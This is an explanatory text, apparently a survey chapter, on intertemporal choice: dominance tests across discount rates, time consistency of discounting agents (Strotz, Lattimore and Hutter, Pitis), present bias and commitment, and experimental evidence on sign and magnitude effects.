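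Exponential discounters with different discount rates can agree about a stream even when agents with different horizons disagree. The stream (2, −5, 5, −2) has running totals of 2, −3, 2 and 0, so an agent with a horizon of one period accepts it and an agent with a horizon of two periods refuses it. An exponential discounter accepts it at every positive discount rate, though showing this takes a more sensitive test than checking the running totals.

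### A more sensitive test

Foster and Mitra base this test on work by the mathematician Sergei Bernstein (1915). It is easiest to follow if we value the stream at its last date instead of its first, which means multiplying the present value by (1 + r) once for each period after period 0. This cannot change the sign. For (2, −5, 5, −2) the value at the last date is

2(1 + r)³ − 5(1 + r)² + 5(1 + r) − 2 = 2r³ + r² + r.

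No coefficient on the right is negative, so the value is positive at every positive discount rate. At a rate of zero the rewards cancel exactly. The numbers 2, 1, 1 and 0 are the stream's Bernstein coefficients. For (4, −29, 62, −40) the same steps give

4(1 + r)³ − 29(1 + r)² + 62(1 + r) − 40 = 4r³ − 17r² + 16r − 3.

| | (2, −5, 5, −2) | (4, −29, 62, −40) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of sign in the rewards | 3 | 3 |
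| Running totals | 2, −3, 2, 0 | 4, −25, 37, −3 |
| Bernstein coefficients | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 4, −17, 16, −3 |
| Positive rates at which the decision reverses | none | 25%, 100%, 300% |

The two streams have the same pattern of signs, so counting sign changes in the rewards cannot tell them apart, but counting sign changes in the Bernstein coefficients can. A positive r corresponds to a γ between 0 and 1, so applying Descartes' rule to these coefficients bounds the number of roots in that range only.

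For rewards c₀, c₁, c₂ and c₃, the coefficients are c₀, 3c₀ + c₁, 3c₀ + 2c₁ + c₂ and c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + c₃. Earlier rewards therefore get more weight than they do in the running totals. In the stream (2, −5, 5, −2), the second coefficient is 3 × 2 − 5 = +1, while the second running total is 2 − 5 = −3.

A stream can be worth accepting at every rate even if one of its Bernstein coefficients is negative. The stream (2, −5, 5), from the example of projects A and B, has coefficients 2, −1 and 2. Adding a period with a reward of 0 leaves the present value unchanged but changes the coefficients to 2, 1, 1 and 2, because each middle coefficient is now the sum of two neighbours from the old list. Foster and Mitra prove that if one option is better at every positive rate, adding enough of these zero-reward periods always removes the negative coefficients.

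It may take many zeros. The stream (1, −6, 10, 1) needs 16, because its present value falls to about 0.13 near γ = 0.29. A stream needs no zeros if all the roots of its polynomial are real, but Foster and Mitra admit that finding the roots is nearly the same as solving the original problem. They also suggest plotting the present value at many closely spaced discount factors. This is probably the best approach in practice, although a coarse plot could miss a reversal over a narrow range.

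How often one option dominates is less clear. Foster and Mitra report that the economist Irving Fisher knew of such cases in 1930 but tried hard to convince readers that they were not the norm. Foster and Mitra stress that dominance is far from impossible, and recommend that anyone who evaluates a project at one discount rate also report whether other rates would change the result.

### Rates that vary from period to period

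*Financial Measurement of Capital Investments* derives ranking by present value from a set of axioms. An agent must prefer more money in some period if it gets no less in any other, and must prefer to receive the same total sooner. It must prefer one option to another exactly when it prefers the stream of differences between them to doing nothing. Its preferences must also satisfy a continuity condition. These axioms don't determine the interest rates, which may differ between periods. A single rate requires a further axiom of temporal consistency.

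Without that further axiom, fewer comparisons hold for every agent. Suppose an agent discounts the first period of delay by a factor of 0.9 and each later one by 0.1. Its weights are 1, 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009, so it values (2, −5, 5, −2) at −2.07. In effect, it has a horizon of two periods. We can imitate any horizon by choosing factors close to 1 up to some date and close to 0 afterwards, so an option that is better for all such agents must pass the running-total test. Foster and Mitra show that passing the test is both necessary and sufficient in this case.

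| Weights the agent may use | Condition for one option to be better under all of them |
|---|---|
| One constant positive discount rate | No negative Bernstein coefficient, once enough zeros have been added |
| Any weights that fall with each period of delay | No negative running total |
| Any weights between 0 and 1 on future periods | No negative reward in the difference stream |

In each row, at least one number must also be positive. In the last row, an agent can put nearly all its weight on a single period, so one negative reward is enough to cause disagreement.

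Hyperbolic discount rates change with delay, but hyperbolic weights are an average of exponential weights, as in Sozou's model. A stream with a positive present value at every constant rate therefore has a positive value under hyperbolic weights too, even if it fails the stricter running-total test. For example, a hyperbolic discounter accepts (2, −5, 5, −2) whatever the value of k.

Øyvind Bøhren and Terje Hansen (1980) had earlier found much the same running-total result. They and Ekern, whose *Time Dominance Efficiency Analysis* appeared in 1981, studied what is now called time dominance, in which one option is better under a whole class of discount functions. The broadest class they considered contains every function that falls with delay. A narrower class contains only functions that fall more and more slowly, as exponential and hyperbolic weights do. To test whether all the functions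 in this narrower class agree, we take running totals of the running totals and check that neither these new sums nor the undiscounted total is ever negative.

For (2, −5, 5, −2), the new sums are 2, −1, 1 and 1, so the stream fails. For example, the weights 1, 0.6, 0.21 and 0.2, which fall by less at each step, give it a value of −0.35. Both classes include all exponential functions, so a stream that passes either test is worth accepting at every constant rate, but a stream that fails may be too.

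### Agreeing on a range

People who can't agree on a discount rate may still agree on limits for it. Foster and Mitra compare the projects (−6, 8) and (−2, 3). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−4, 5), so the larger project is better at rates below 25% and the smaller one at rates above. If everyone accepts that the rate lies between 1% and 25%, they should all choose the larger project. The tests for dominance also work on a limited range of γ, once a change of variable maps that range onto 0 to 1.

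Whether a range settles the matter can depend on the length of a period. The four-period stream has reversal points at 25%, 100% and 300% per period, which correspond to these yearly rates:

| Length of a period | Refuse below | Accept between | Refuse between | Accept above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 25% and 100% | 100% and 300% | 300% |
| 10 years | 2.3% | 2.3% and 7.2% | 7.2% and 14.9% | 14.9% |
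| 30 years | 0.7% | 0.7% and 2.3% | 2.3% and 4.7% | 4.7% |

If each period is a year, a government choosing between discount rates of 1% and 7% should refuse at either rate. If each period is 30 years, it should refuse at 0.5%, accept at 1.5%, refuse at 3% and accept at 5%, so it matters how governments and firms choose a rate.

Some disagreements within the range may not matter either. Foster and Mitra suggest that we might still rank the first project above the second if the second is better only at rates where both have a negative present value. At those rates, the agent would do better to take neither.

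### Adding risk

All these tests assume that the agent knows the rewards. In *Spaces for agreement*, Dietz and Matei (2015) extended time dominance to uncertain rewards. They looked for choices that people would all agree on even if they discounted differently and had different utility functions, which describe how the value of an extra unit of consumption depends on how much someone already has.

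Dietz and Matei use simulated data to calculate the running total of payoffs in each possible future. At each date, they sort each option's totals from worst to best, then compare the worst total under one option with the worst under the other, the next worst with the next worst, and so on. If one option is never behind at any date, they conclude that everyone who prefers more to less, and sooner to later, should choose it.

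Dietz and Matei applied this to climate policy, using a version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. Each of five policies capped carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at a different level, from 450 to 650 parts per million (ppm). They ran the model 1,000 times, with random values for eight uncertain quantities, including productivity growth and the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide.

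No policy dominated doing nothing, even when people who like risk were excluded. Cutting emissions costs money in the early decades, before it prevents much damage. In futures where productivity grows very slowly, people are poor and emissions are low anyway, so even mild cuts cost more than they save.

Exact dominance is a very strict standard, though. Dietz and Matei borrow an example in which one gamble pays $1 million with probability 0.99 and $0.50 otherwise, while the alternative is $1 for certain. Almost everyone would take the gamble, but it does not dominate, because someone who had no use for more than $1 would refuse it. They therefore also measured the size of any violation of dominance as a share of the total difference between two options. When they compared limits on emissions with doing nothing, this share ranged from 0.009% for the 650 ppm limit to 0.388% for 450 ppm. They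 concluded that only people with extreme preferences would oppose large cuts in emissions.

That conclusion depends on what counts as extreme. If the violation share is v, their theorem guarantees agreement among people for whom a certain ratio is at most 1/v − 1. The ratio is the largest value divided by the smallest value of the speed at which the discount weight falls times the value of an extra unit of consumption. For someone who values every unit of consumption equally and discounts exponentially at rate δ, the ratio after T years is e^(δT). Over 230 years, the period for which Dietz and Matei optimised emissions, this gives the following limits.

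| Comparison | Violation share | Largest ratio covered | Highest yearly discount rate covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 ppm limit against no policy | 0.009% | about 11,000 | about 4% |
| 450 ppm limit against no policy | 0.388% | about 257 | about 2.4% |
| 450 ppm limit against 500 ppm limit | 3.7% | about 26 | about 1.4% |

Nordhaus's early work used a pure time preference of 3% a year, a fairly conventional figure that lies outside the last two limits. The limits are tighter for people who think an extra unit of consumption matters less to the rich. Dietz and Matei designed the policies with a rate of 1.5% and a utility function under which doubling someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth a quarter as much. Those preferences meet the condition for ranking the 450 ppm limit above no policy only if the highest consumption level is less than about three times the lowest. At 1% growth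 a year, consumption would more than triple in little over a century.

People outside these limits may still favour the stricter policies, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Dietz and Matei acknowledge that there is little evidence about which preferences are extreme, though they think the violations are small enough for this to matter little. Their argument is more convincing when comparing a mild policy with no policy than when comparing a 450 ppm limit with a 500 ppm one. The results also depend on the model, especially on the small chance that strong warming causes very severe damage, which accounts for most of the benefit of cutting emissions.

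## Will the agent keep to its plan?

So far the agent has chosen at the moment the rewards begin. Suppose instead that it learns of the stream (+4, −29, +62, −40) one period early and makes a plan using the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt), with k = 1.

| When the agent considers the stream | Weights on the four rewards | Sum | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period before it starts | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 2 − 9.67 + 15.5 − 8 | −1/6 | refuse |
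| When it starts | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 4 − 14.5 + 20.67 − 10 | +1/6 | accept |

The agent plans to refuse but then accepts, although the rewards have not changed and it has learned nothing new. When the stream comes one period closer, the weight on the gain of 4 doubles, while the weight on the loss of 40 rises by only a quarter.

An agent is time consistent if, without new information, a plan that is best now is still best when its later steps come due. Exponential discounters are time consistent because an extra period of delay rescales the total value without changing its sign. With γ = 0.7, the stream is worth 0.36 when it starts and 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.25 one period earlier.

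An agent with hyperbolic weights can keep to its plan, as Sozou's agent with an unknown hazard rate does. The agent in the table changes its plan because it goes back to the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 whenever it reconsiders.

### Strotz's result

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over a period, with no risk. The best plan makes an extra unit of consumption equally valuable at every date, after discounting. Strotz asked whether the person would still want to follow this plan later.

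Suppose a person has 110 to spend over three periods with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and doubling consumption in a period halves the value of an extra unit. The best plan is to spend in proportion to the weights, which gives 60, 30 and 20. After the first period, 50 is left. The two remaining periods now have weights of 1 and 1/2, so the person spends 33.3 instead of the planned 30 and leaves 16.7 for the last period. With exponential weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the person would plan to spend twice as much in the second period as in the third, and would still want to when the second period came.

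Strotz proved that when the weights depend only on how far away a date is, the person is sure to keep to the plan only if the weights fall at a constant percentage rate. In his example, the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

### Weights that change with age

Strotz's person uses the same discount function throughout life. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) let the agent use a different list of weights in each period. They were thinking partly of people, who plan a few months ahead as children and think about retirement as adults. They proved that such an agent is time consistent in all environments exactly when each later list is proportional to the first over the remaining periods.

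Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which option is best, which proves half of the claim. For the other half, suppose the weight of a later date relative to an earlier one changes. Then there is a pair of rewards, one on each date, for which the earlier reward as a fraction of the later one lies between the old ratio and the new one, and the agent's choice between them reverses. For example, under hyperbolic weights with k = 1, the weight of period 3 relative to period 2 falls from 0.75 at period 0 to 0.5 at period 2. If the agent can have 0.6 in period 2 or 1 in period 3, it plans at period 0 to wait, because 0.6 is less than 0.75, but at period 2 it takes the 0.6, because 0.6 is more than 0.5.

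The theorem sorts the common ways of weighting rewards:

| Way of weighting | Weight that an agent of age k gives to date t | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to a final date, 0 after it | yes |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next H periods, 0 after them | no |
| Exponential | γ^(t − k) | yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), with κ positive | no |
| Power | 1/t^β, with β greater than 1 | yes |

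A fixed lifetime and a moving horizon both ignore everything beyond a cut-off, but the moving horizon's cut-off moves later as time passes. An agent with a moving horizon of three periods therefore plans, one period before the four-period stream starts, to refuse it, but accepts it when it starts. An agent whose lifetime ends after period 2 plans to accept the stream and does so.

An agent that uses power discounting becomes more patient as it gets older but is still time consistent. Its weights depend on the date, counted from the start of its life. With β = 2, about half the remaining weight lies on the next 10 periods at age 10 and on the next 1,000 periods at age 1,000. The agent never revises a plan, because the relative weights of any two future dates stay the same as it ages. Date 11, for example, always has about 83% of the weight of date 10.

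Lattimore and Hutter point out that a growing horizon may help an agent that has to learn about its environment. An exponential discounter has no reason to explore beyond a certain point, because the benefit of further knowledge comes too late to count for much. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends power discounting for artificial agents because it combines consistency with a growing horizon. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results about a learning agent to other time-consistent weights, but only to those that fall faster than exponential ones. This excludes power weights, which eventually fall more slowly.

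### The agent that waits for ever

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent with a moving horizon never carries out its plan. In each period the agent can either collect a reward, after which it gets nothing more, or wait. The reward is 1/2 in the first period, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. The agent counts the current period and the next one equally and ignores the rest. In the first period it prefers 2/3 next period to 1/2 now, so it waits. In the second period it prefers 3/4 to 2/3, so it waits again. It always plans to collect the reward one period later, so it never receives anything.

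Looking further ahead does not help. An agent with a moving horizon of 100 periods plans to collect the reward at the end of its horizon, but that end moves one period later at each step, so the agent keeps postponing. An agent with a horizon of one period considers only the present, so it takes 1/2 immediately and does better than both agents with longer horizons.

An exponential discounter eventually stops waiting and takes the reward. At the start, a reward taken after n periods is worth γⁿ(n + 1)/(n + 2). With γ = 0.9 this is 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the agent plans to wait two periods and take 3/4. After two periods it still prefers 3/4 immediately to 4/5 one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72, so it keeps to its plan. With γ = 0.999 it waits 30 periods and takes 31/32. An agent that did not discount would have no best time to stop, because waiting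 another period always increases the reward.

Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead have a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think serious failures are rare in practice, because there are few games where a player can keep getting slightly more by waiting. They also proved that an agent loses little if its weights are nearly consistent. Judged by the agent's first list of weights, the loss is at most roughly the sum of the differences between successive lists.

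This bound applies to an exponential discounter that ignores rewards beyond a certain number of periods to save computation. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10. Ignoring everything beyond 50 periods then reduces the agent's total by less than 0.06. The guarantee is much weaker for a cut-off at 10 periods, where the bound is above 2.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

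Economists often replace hyperbolic weights with a simpler version, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting or present bias. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed it in 1968, and the economist David Laibson took it up in the 1990s. The value of a stream u₀, u₁, u₂, … is

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of all later rewards. Laibson (2018) illustrates this in lecture slides with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. With these values, the four-period stream is worth 4 − 7/2 = +0.5 when it starts and −3/2 = −1.5 at any earlier date. The agent therefore plans to refuse the stream but accepts it when it starts, as the hyperbolic discounter did.

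*Doing It Now or Later*, by O'Donoghue and Rabin, gives an everyday example. In February, nearly everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April arrives, most people are apt to put the work off. Experiments have found many such reversals of preference. How a present-biased person responds to these reversals depends on whether they expect them. A naive person believes that they will keep to today's plan, while a sophisticated person knows how their preferences will change.

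Suppose a job takes 10 minutes today and 10% longer for each day of delay, with a deadline in 30 days. The benefit is the same whenever the person does it, β is 0.8 and δ is 1. Doing the job tomorrow takes 11 minutes, which count as 8.8 today, so a naive person decides to do it tomorrow. They make the same decision each day until the deadline, when the job takes 174 minutes. A sophisticated person knows that they may keep putting the job off. They would accept a delay of one or two days, but after three days the job would count as 10.6 minutes today, more than the 10 it takes now, so they do it within two days.

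Foresight can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose a bottle of wine would give 10 units of pleasure if drunk in the first year, 15 in the second, 24 in the third and 40 in the fourth. An owner with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 would drink it in the third year if it were still unopened, because 24 is more than half of 40. A naive owner does not foresee this, waits for the 40 and gets 24. A sophisticated owner foresees it and so would drink the wine in the second year, because 15 is more than half of 24. Foreseeing that too, the sophisticated owner drinks it in the first year, because 10 is more than half of 15.

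O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that this pattern holds generally in their model of a task that a person does exactly once. If the costs come first, even a slight present bias can severely harm naive people but not sophisticated ones. If the rewards come first, the reverse is true.

### Commitment

A sophisticated agent may try to restrict its own later choices, which Strotz called precommitment. One period before the four-period stream starts, the hyperbolic discounter would give up a reward of up to 1/6 to have the offer withdrawn for good. Strotz's examples included Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid poor returns. He had his university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest he could have used. He thought uncertainty about the future kept people from committing themselves more often, and that they would also give something up to keep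 their options open.

In Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), consumers commit themselves by holding an asset that they must start to sell one period before they receive the money, so they cannot spend it on impulse. The paper suggests that financial innovation may have caused the decline in American savings rates at the time by making savings easier to reach, and that easier access could leave people worse off. An exponential discounter in the same position could only gain from easier access.

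People who pay to restrict themselves must have some foresight, since a naive person would see no need to. But O'Donoghue and Rabin also note that people repeatedly fail to give up smoking while predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow. Most people are probably somewhere between having no foresight and having perfect foresight.

### A plan as an agreement between selves

An agent that can't commit can instead reject any plan it would later abandon and pick the best of the rest, which Strotz called consistent planning. In a small example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take 4 in the first period and nothing afterwards, or take 1 and choose again in the second period. It would then choose between 3 in the second period, and 1 in the second period followed by 3 in the third. In the first period, its weights on the three periods are 2, 1 and 2. In the second period, its weights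 on the last two are 3 and 1. The agent initially prefers the plan of taking 1, 1 and then 3, which is worth 9, but in the second period it would take the 3 immediately. Taking 1 first would therefore be worth only 5, so a consistent planner takes the 4, which is worth 8.

| Agent | Rewards received | Value by the first period's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1, 3, 0 | 5 |
| Sophisticated, cannot commit | 4, 0, 0 | 8 |
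| Able to commit | 1, 1, 3 | 9 |

The naive agent starts on the plan worth 9, but in the second period it values an immediate reward of 3 at 9 and the rest of its plan at 6, so it abandons the plan. The sophisticated agent works backwards from the last choice, sees that it would not keep to the plan worth 9, and takes the 4.

To apply game theory, we treat the agent in each period as a separate player, or "self", that controls only that period's action. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no self, judging by its own weights, could do better by changing its action while the later selves keep to the policy. Lattimore and Hutter proved that at least one equilibrium exists for any weights under which the distant future matters little enough, provided that rewards are bounded.

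An agent may have more than one equilibrium. In the example with rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the agent that counts two periods has exactly two. In one, it collects in any odd-numbered period, so it takes 1/2 immediately. In the other, it collects in any even-numbered period, so it waits once and takes 2/3. Each is stable because a self that expects its successor to wait would rather collect now. Either is much better than waiting for ever, but the theory does not determine which the selves will follow. Lattimore and Hutter see this as a further reason to give an agent time-consistent weights.

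Equilibria can also be hard to compute. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that always discount exponentially but whose discount factor changes from one period to the next. In its example, the agent can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With a factor of 0.95, it plans to wait for the 110, since 0.95 × 110 is 104.5. One step later its factor is 0.75, which makes the 110 worth 82.5 at step 3, so it switches to the 100.

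If the discount factor settles towards a fixed value, the later selves eventually all follow the same policy, unless that value is one of the finitely many at which two different policies tie for best. When they do, an algorithm can start from that shared policy and work backwards to the present. A computer can find a best policy efficiently when the discount factor is constant, but Gan and colleagues proved that when it changes, deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This is true even if the factor changes only once, from a constant to zero after some date T.

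The problem is hard because a short description can specify a very distant date, T. Forty binary digits can write a T of about a trillion, and working backwards from there would take at least a trillion steps. If T is small, the problem is no longer hard. An agent can also settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no self could gain more than a small amount by deviating. The time needed to find one grows roughly with the square of the number of periods before the factor nearly stops changing.

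### Two goals with different discount factors

An agent can be inconsistent even if it discounts each of its goals exponentially. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses between work and play in every period. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares mostly about playing today. Work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted values.

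| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same four values, so it plays again. It ends up playing for ever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proved that the problem does not depend on these numbers. He required the combined preferences to satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, to be time consistent, and to rank two options equally whenever they are equally good for every separate goal. Preferences that depend only on the current state can meet all these conditions if the goals share a discount factor, but not if the discount factors are arbitrary.

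The agent can keep to its plan by remembering how much it has already discounted each goal. Today it gives tomorrow's play a weight of 0.5 and tomorrow's work a weight of 0.9. If it still uses those weights tomorrow, working for ever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 and playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so it starts work as planned. It needs to store only one extra number per goal. In effect, this meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for each goal separately.

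In *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, Armstrong (2017) considers a similar agent with a long-term and a short-term reward. He points out that if the agent stays consistent by fixing today's weights, it soon in effect forgets the short-term reward. In Pitis's example, after ten periods play has about 0.3% of the weight of work. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied to Armstrong that fixing the weights is correct by definition, since an agent that designs its successor should give it the goals the agent has now. Kosoy is right about what today's agent should want, but this does not settle whether today's agent should decide for all the later ones.

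Pitis thinks the agent should not keep to its earlier plan, which he compares to making the living carry out their ancestors' preferences. He proposes a compromise in which the influence of past weights gradually fades. In one test, the agent's tastes shift over ten periods towards occasional play. With slowly fading weights, it plays once, works for 50 periods and then plays in every tenth period. By the first period's standards, this is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for playing once and then working for ever. An agent with no memory of past weights achieves only 2.635 by the same standards.

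### Irrational or only costly?

Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose later preferences conflict with their present ones. He thought a rational person only had to take the conflict into account. On this view, the naive agent's mistake is a false belief about what it will do.

Whether others can exploit an inconsistent agent depends on which of its later choices it foresees. Someone could try to charge the hyperbolic discounter 0.1 to cancel the four-period stream, and then another 0.1 to restore the offer once the stream is about to start. A naive agent would not pay for the cancellation, since it expects to refuse the stream anyway. A sophisticated agent would foresee that it would buy the offer back, so it would pay only for a cancellation that nobody could undo. The trick works on an agent that foresees that it would accept the stream but not that it would buy the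 offer back.

The harm from inconsistency depends on whose weights we use to measure it. O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer the long-run view, meaning what a fully informed person would now want for their future behaviour. Strotz was more doubtful. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", so weighing their interests is like weighing those of different people. But he would trust someone to plan their spending as long as the plan began a couple of years later, so that no immediate pleasure was at stake.

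We don't always have to choose a standpoint. In Pitis's example, the agent in every period would prefer working for ever, worth 3.00, to playing for ever, worth 1.00, so playing for ever is a mistake by the standards of every period. But the earlier and later selves disagree about the four-period stream. Accepting it is worth −1/6 to the earlier self and +1/6 to the later self, and each is right by its own weights. The undiscounted total is −3, so on the long-run view the agent should reject the stream, as the earlier self prefers.

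A time-consistent agent can also be short-sighted. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.1 plans from the start to accept the four-period stream for its first reward of 4, and then does so. Strotz acknowledged that a person who keeps breaking their plans may still spend more cautiously than a consistent person who discounts more steeply.

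## How do people weigh delayed gains against delayed losses?

Unlike the agents described so far, people mostly don't apply the same discount function to gains and losses. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler reported that people discount gains more steeply than losses, a pattern now known as the sign effect, and that the discount rates implied by their answers fall as the delay grows. Later researchers have found both patterns many times, though the results depend heavily on how they ask the question.

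### Measuring a discount rate

Thaler asked people how large a later prize would have to be for them to find it as attractive as $15 immediately. Collins's *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives the median answers for delays of three months, one year and three years. Another set of Thaler's questions used delays of one month, one year and ten years.

| Delay | Median answer | Implied yearly rate, continuously compounded |
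|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | 345% |
| 3 months | $30 | 277% |
| 1 year | $60 in one set, $50 in the other | 139% and 120% |
| 3 years | $100 | 63% |
| 10 years | $100 | 19% |

An exponential discounter who wanted $30 after three months would want $240 after a year and over $61,000 after three years. Answers like those Thaler collected are a large part of why economists turned to hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic models.

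Most of the fall in value seems to happen early. Collins notes that, across studies, the relationship between discount factor and delay disappears once we leave out those with horizons of a year or less. In *Functional Characterization of Choice-Implied Subjective Time in Intertemporal Financial Decisions* (2026), a study of 60 people, the average discount curve also fell fastest in the first months. But individuals varied widely, from people whose curves were almost flat to one person who gave almost no value to money a year away.

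Many experimenters offer choices instead of asking for an amount. Some use a price list, where each row pairs a fixed payment at one date with a different payment at another. The row where a person switches from one date to the other shows roughly where they are indifferent. *I Choose For You* (2026) used such lists with 267 American adults and paid a fifth of them according to one randomly chosen row, which gave participants a reason to answer every row honestly. Another method adjusts the offer after each choice. In *When immediate losses are followed by delayed gains*, Estle, Green and Myerson (2019) first offered $40 now or $80 later. They then lowered the immediate amount if the person took it and raised it if the person preferred to wait, halving the size of the adjustment each time. Six choices located the indifference point to within about 1% of the delayed amount.

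Published estimates of discount rates range from 0% to thousands of percent a year. Part of the spread comes from converting answers into yearly rates. Suppose someone wants an extra $5 for waiting, however long the wait. On $15, this implies a yearly rate of 345% if the wait is a month and 29% if it is a year. Scholten, Walters and colleagues (2024), in *The Unified Tradeoff Model*, call such a fixed reaction to waiting "time bias" and distinguish it from time preference, which grows with the length of the wait. Estimates also depend on how the choice is worded. Scholten and Read, in *Time and Outcome Framing in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, describe a robust finding that people discount a receipt more when someone proposes to delay it than when someone proposes to bring it forward over the same interval, whereas they discount a payment more when someone proposes to bring it forward.

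A deeper problem is that people can save and borrow money. Suppose someone can choose 100 now or 110 in a year, and can borrow at 6%. Even if they want to spend 100 today, they should choose the 110, borrow 100, repay 106 and keep the other 4. If savings accounts paid 15%, even a very patient person should take the 100 and save it. Scholten, Walters and colleagues explain that, in standard economic theory, the choice should therefore depend on the interest rates a person faces and not on when they want to spend the money. Hardly anyone can borrow or save at 277%, so Thaler's participants were not reasoning this way. But people who can't borrow, or who doubt that the later payment will arrive, may have good reason to want the money now, and the experimenter may mistake this for impatience.

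### The sign of the outcome and the size of the stakes

In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, the largest test of the sign effect covered here, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) analysed hypothetical choices by 13,629 people in 61 countries. Participants first chose between receiving about a tenth of the local monthly household income immediately and 10% more in a year ($500 or $550 in the United States). Those who took the immediate money were then offered larger delayed amounts, up to $750, and those who waited were offered smaller ones, down to $505. Participants then made the same kind of choice about paying money, and about gains ten times as large.

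Someone shows the sign effect if they would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. They discount the gain at more than 10% a year and the loss at less. Ruggeri and colleagues found this pattern in 40.1% of participants. In 49 of the 61 countries studied, it was the most common of the five anomalies they tested, though 46% of all participants showed none of the five. Differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in overall discounting.

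If prices rise by 50% in a year, $550 at the end of the year buys about a quarter less than $500 does now, so taking the $500 isn't necessarily a sign of impatience. Participants in countries with extreme inflation did discount gains very steeply. Inflation should also have made them eager to postpone payments, but they didn't discount payments as steeply, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The magnitude effect is the tendency to discount large gains less steeply than small ones. Someone who is indifferent between $100 today and $200 in a year will typically prefer $2,000 in a year to $1,000 today. Only 13.8% of participants in the 61-country study showed the effect on that study's test, but other studies often find it. *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice*, a large study from 2025, found that delay had less influence on choices as rewards grew. *A systematic review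 of delay discounting among workers* (2026) reports the effect in four of its 16 studies. But Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2011) found only a small effect in a representative sample of Danish adults, and it disappeared when they included choices in which both payments were delayed.

People discount large gains less steeply than small ones, which is called the magnitude effect, but the amount makes little difference to how steeply they discount losses. Because of the magnitude effect, multiplying every reward by the same positive number can change a decision, which cannot happen under ordinary discounting. If raising the stakes moved a person's discount factor from 0.7 to 0.9, they would accept the stream (+4, −29, +62, −40) in dollars but refuse it in thousands of dollars.

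### Dread

The sign effect measured in a group may average over people with opposite preferences about when to take a loss. Scholten, Walters and colleagues cite studies in which people chose when to receive or pay a fixed sum. Nearly everyone wanted to receive it sooner, but they split almost evenly over whether to pay sooner or later. If one person discounts losses at 20% a year and another at −10%, their average rate of 5% describes neither person.

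Someone who pays a bill early may simply want to stop thinking about it. Someone who asks for an early date for an unpleasant medical examination may want to escape the dread of waiting. *Why wait?* (2026) shows how dread could produce the sign effect even if a person discounts everything at the same rate r. Suppose a loss of L arrives after time t, and each unit of waiting costs κL in dread. Adding the discounted loss to the discounted dread gives a total cost of

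Le^(−rt) + ∫₀ᵗ κLe^(−rs) ds = L[κ/r + (1 − κ/r)e^(−rt)].

With r at 10% a year, a loss of 100 due in ten years has these present costs:

| Dread per year of waiting, as a share of the loss | Present cost | Preferred date |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37 | later |
| 5% | 68 | later |
| 10% | 100 | indifferent |
| 15% | 132 | now |

An observer who ignored dread would think the person in the second row discounted losses at only about 4% a year. Pleasant anticipation, by contrast, makes people more willing to wait for gains, and sometimes leads them to save the best for last.

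A little dread changes the decision in the four-period stream. With γ = 0.7, the stream is worth +0.36. If the agent also suffers 0.2 in each of the three periods before the loss of 40, dread lowers the stream's value by 0.2 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49) = 0.44, so the agent should refuse.

Besides dread, another possible cause is the reward people miss while they wait. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* (2025) describes an agent that maximises its reward per unit of time and could earn rewards elsewhere. While it waits, it misses some of those other rewards, which makes a delayed reward less attractive and a delayed punishment worse. The agent therefore seems to discount rewards more steeply than punishments. This difference disappears if the agent can earn nothing elsewhere, so an experimenter could test this explanation by varying what people can do while they wait.

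### Sequences that get better

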